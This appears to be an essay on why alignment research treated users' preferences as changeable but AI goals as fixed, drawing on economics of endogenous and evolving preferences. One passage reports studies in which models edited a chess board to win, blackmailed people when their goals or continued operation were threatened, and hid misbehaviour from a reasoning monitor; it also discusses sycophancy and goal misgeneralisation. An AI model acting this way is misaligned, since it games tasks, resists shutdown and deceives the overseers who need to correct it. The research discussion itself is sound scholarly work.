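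Philosophical work on nudges also contributed. In a paper on endogenous preferences, L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if the person judges herself better off afterwards. Richard Pettigrew objected that a manipulated person might pass this test, and argued that she should approve of the nudge both before and after it. Carroll and colleagues require every version of a person to do at least as well as it would under inaction, and they say this rule generalises Pettigrew's condition.

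Researchers studying users' preferences therefore seem to have found the problem through reinforcement learning and described people mainly with behavioural science. Apart from Ao and Wu's model, they used economics mainly in one simulation and in parts of their description of people and their argument about welfare. Economics may also have influenced them without being cited, since researchers can absorb an idea from textbooks or colleagues. Their citations of economics don't prove much influence, especially those in an appendix that compares a finished framework with older work.

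On the agent side, Brennan and colleagues draw on a different branch of economics. They contrast theories of incentives and contracts, which generally take an agent's preferences as given, with evolutionary theories, which try to explain where those preferences came from. For the evolutionary theories they cite Güth and Yaari, Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson, none of whom appears in the 2024 list. Of the human-side works in the table, only Ao and Wu's uses a model from the same branch.

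### Users inside the environment, rewards outside it

Six explanations could account for researchers' greater attention to users. Authors have given reasons for treating human preferences as fixed, and some have said why they chose to study users. It is an inference that any of these reasons also led researchers to study the AI's own goals less.

One explanation lies in the Markov decision process, in which the state changes from step to step but the reward function stays as the designer wrote it. A recommender's users are part of the environment, so a researcher can let their tastes change without altering the model's structure. Carroll and colleagues describe the dynamics of users' preferences as one part of the environment that a system has to model to earn reward. The AI's objective is not part of that environment, and Kanwal and Tran write that standard reinforcement learning usually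 encodes preferences as a fixed reward outside the system's state.

This explanation treats users' preferences and the AI's goals differently, as it must to explain why the idea was applied more to one than the other. It fits the work of Everitt and colleagues least well, because they made the agent's utility function changeable by adding it to the agent's actions. The standard model therefore made the AI's goals easy to overlook, but not especially hard to vary. The model also equates the AI's goal with its reward function. If a goal is instead a disposition that training builds into the network, reinforcement learning changes it continually, and the reward function is only one of the causes.

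Another explanation is that fixed goals make it easier to prove that a system is safe. To prove what an agent will do, researchers have to specify what the agent is trying to achieve, and the theorem about realistic agents relies on the agent judging every change by its current utility function.

Research on users' changing preferences also benefited from assuming that the AI's goals were fixed. The economist Thomas Schelling, who studied self-control, described people who can't keep to their own plans and look for someone else to enforce them. Carroll and colleagues compare the AI in their model to such an enforcer. They say that they avoid most problems of inconsistent planning because an AI, unlike a person, can commit itself to a plan, provided that the person can't switch it off. If the AI's goals could also change, it might need something else to hold it to its plans.

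Yet the same authors also call the assumption of static human preferences convenient, and they dropped it anyway. Brennan and colleagues fit the convenience explanation worst, because they prove theorems about an AI whose dispositions change. They do this by holding the environment fixed, so that in their baseline model humans reward each action with the same probability in every generation, whatever the agents have done. Convenience explains why researchers hold something fixed, but not why they so often chose to fix the AI's goals.

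### Harms, data and the question of authority

Researchers had documented motives for studying the users of recommender systems, where they could see harms and had plenty of recorded behaviour to study. Carroll and colleagues say that companies increasingly optimised for long-term engagement. Their method was designed to learn from the lists that platforms show and the items that users pick. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changing people's feeds altered the emotions they expressed.

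Comparable incidents involving AI agents came later. Brennan and colleagues open with the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, then list studies from 2025. In one, models that couldn't beat a chess engine sometimes edited the board. In another, models resorted to blackmail in simulated deployments when something threatened their goals or their continued operation. In a third, researchers penalised misbehaviour visible in a model's written reasoning, and under enough pressure the model hid the misbehaviour instead of stopping. An economic paper on how AI dispositions form followed soon after, which fits the idea that research follows visible harm. However, Hubinger and colleagues described the problem of learned goals in 2019, before any of these cases.

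The availability of data explains less of this difference. Nobody can observe a user's preferences directly, so the 2022 study used simulated people. But Langosco and colleagues could train an agent in a video game, move the coin and watch where the agent went. Their study is the strongest counterexample, because its data on learned goals were better than any platform's data on its users' tastes.

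When a person's preferences change, there is also the question of whose judgement has authority. Carroll and colleagues introduce their paper with Alice, who asks an assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food and later tells it to ignore this and order some. If the assistant weakened her concern for her health because that made her easier to satisfy, she may be truly satisfied with the result, though her earlier self would have been horrified. An agent that learns to run right instead of fetching a coin does not raise this question. Its developers judge it by what they wanted, and few people would say that its earlier goal deserved respect.

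This explains why work on users' preferences attracted moral philosophers and cites welfare economists. Franklin and colleagues document the concern, describing their argument that altering users' preferences requires ethical consideration as a major contribution of their paper. This explanation fits Krueger and colleagues worst, because they studied users whose interests drift but asked whether a learning algorithm would exploit the drift. It also doesn't explain why researchers studying the AI's own goals made so little use of the economics of selection, since Güth and Yaari's method predicts which preferences will spread without anyone first deciding whose judgement should count.

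### Separate vocabularies and too few economists

Some of the apparent neglect of the AI's own goals is a difference in terminology. Machine learning researchers described how goals form with terms such as "inner alignment" and "goal misgeneralisation", so they had little reason to look for work on "endogenous preferences".

But research on users also had its own vocabulary. Krueger and colleagues wrote about auto-induced distributional shift, and Kasirzadeh and Evans about user tampering. Others used "performative prediction" for a related problem, in which a system's predictions change the data it will meet later. Carroll and colleagues preferred "cognitive state" to "preference". Their work is the hardest to square with the idea that different vocabulary kept researchers from finding related work, since they used the terms of reinforcement learning and still found and discussed decades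 of economics research. Different vocabulary makes such connections less likely but doesn't rule them out.

The last explanation is that few economists worked on alignment. Researchers' affiliations give this weak support. The 2024 paper's five authors were all at Berkeley, the 2022 paper's were at Berkeley and MIT, and both papers appeared at a machine learning conference. Brennan and colleagues, who turned to the economics of evolving preferences, worked at Harvard Law School and MIT's business school. But an affiliation is only a rough guide to someone's discipline, and a handful of papers can't show how many economists the field has. A bibliometric study could test the explanation by recording authors' training and counting citations between economics and alignment research.

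Having more economists in alignment research might not have changed much. Drawing on histories of economics, Carroll and colleagues list reasons why economists avoided studying how preferences change. Many thought the origin of preferences lay outside economics. Macroeconomists considered changes in institutions far more important for growth. Many microeconomists believed that preferences don't really change, or that modelling the change would be mathematically counterproductive.

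Economists could often explain an apparent change in preferences without assuming that the preferences themselves had changed. Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that people can abandon their plans because of how they discount the future, even if their preferences stay the same. Suppose a woman takes 10% off the value of money for each year of delay, and also halves the value of any money she can't have immediately. She can have £100 in one year or £120 in two. Today these are worth £45 and £48.60 to her, so she plans to wait for the £120. A year later, the £100 is available at once and worth £100 to her, while the £120 is worth £54, so she takes the £100. She still discounts delayed money in the same way, but changes her plan because the £100 no longer involves a wait.

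Early AI theorists adopted the economists' model of an agent with fixed preferences. The 2018 paper on incomplete contracts by Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield fits the last explanation least well. It applied economics directly to the AI's objective but still treated the designer as the source of that objective. Brennan and colleagues group the paper with approaches that take an agent's preferences as given. Alignment research may have lacked a particular branch of economics more than it lacked economists in general.

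Of the six explanations, the question of authority and the standard model's treatment of users as part of the environment seem the strongest, because both distinguish people from AI systems. Convenience and separate vocabularies affected research on both. Visible harm probably explains much of the timing. The number of economists may also matter, but there is too little evidence to say how much.

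### What economics could add

Alignment researchers already know that training can produce goals other than the reward. Economists have studied a similar question about natural selection. Brennan and colleagues cite work showing that it need not favour preferences that directly maximise expected reproductive success, particularly when individuals have limited information or all face the same risk. A similar result for trained agents could help predict which proxies they learn. For example, researchers could vary how well an agent can see the coin in CoinRun, and test whether agents with poorer information learn to pursue things that usually accompany the coin and are easier to see.

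Economics could also join the two sides in one model. Suppose users' taste for flattery is θ, and s is how much flattery a chatbot supplies. Developers retrain each version until it supplies the amount that users rate most highly, and users get used to what they receive:

sₜ = θₜ, with θₜ₊₁ = 2 + sₜ/2

In an example with invented numbers, users start with a taste of 2. The first version of the chatbot supplies 2, and their taste rises to 3. The next version supplies 3, their taste rises to 3.5, and both figures eventually settle at 4. A study of training that treated the raters as fixed would predict a chatbot that supplies 2, while a study of users that kept the chatbot fixed at 2 would predict a taste of 3. Neither would find the equilibrium, where users' taste and the chatbot's behaviour no longer change each other.

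The gap can be much larger. If each unit of flattery added 0.8 to users' taste instead of 0.5, the figures would settle at 10, while the study with fixed raters would still predict 2. Separate studies of each side can estimate the two equations, but finding where the figures settle requires solving them together.

Such an analysis would fit into the model of Brennan and colleagues. They describe their reward frequency, the share of occasions on which humans reward the task, as what economists call a reduced form, because it leaves out who judges the agent and by what criteria. It can represent a training loop that keeps the best copies, a customer who gives the next job to the agent that finished the last one, or a platform that cuts off an agent for breaking a rule. An economist could replace this number with a model of the people who give the rewards, including how they respond when the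 agents' behaviour changes.

Those people include the companies that choose the training. Carroll and colleagues ask what would go wrong even if designers cared only about users' welfare, and note that strong economic incentives will often work against that aim. A company that earns more when users return has reason to reward different behaviour in its AI than a company that charges for finished tasks. Economists could model how companies choose what to reward, but they would need machine learning researchers to tell them what dispositions each kind of training produces.

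### Where people and trained models differ

A developer has far more control over a model's training than any institution has over a person's upbringing. To learn how the loudspeakers affected the music listener's taste, an economist needs to compare the town with one without them. A developer can save a model, train one copy in each setting and compare the results, repeating this to average out chance. Carroll and colleagues had to train extra networks to estimate how a user's preferences would have developed under another recommender. Developers can observe the equivalent directly for an AI model, though this requires more training.

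Inheritance also works differently for AI, because children don't genetically inherit the habits their parents acquired, but a copy of a trained model has everything the original learned. Brennan and colleagues cite a 1991 paper by Doyne Farmer and Alletta Belin, who expected artificial life to evolve in this way and compared it to human culture. Models of cultural transmission, like the one Bowles used, may therefore suit AI better than models of genetic evolution. But models of cultural transmission usually assume that people learn imperfectly from several others, whereas a company can copy one AI model exactly and deploy it everywhere.

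Exact copies of an AI can also fail together, because they share one policy. People differ in temperament, so a change in circumstances rarely makes all of them fail. Economists who modeled the copies as independent individuals would miss the shared risk that leads to probability matching.

The largest difference is that developers can select models on purpose, whereas the indirect evolutionary approach doesn't require anyone to intend the result. A developer can look ahead, reject a successful model because it seems dangerous, and train it again. The process then resembles animal breeding more than natural selection, and explaining the result requires including the developer's aims.

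That control is limited because developers can select only on traits they notice. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update within days once the problem was obvious, but its release checks had missed it. If a disposition raises ratings or sales and no test detects it, developers may spread it unintentionally, and models of unplanned selection then apply quite well. Retraining has a similar limit, since developers may repeat it as often as they like and still not know which goal the model has learned.
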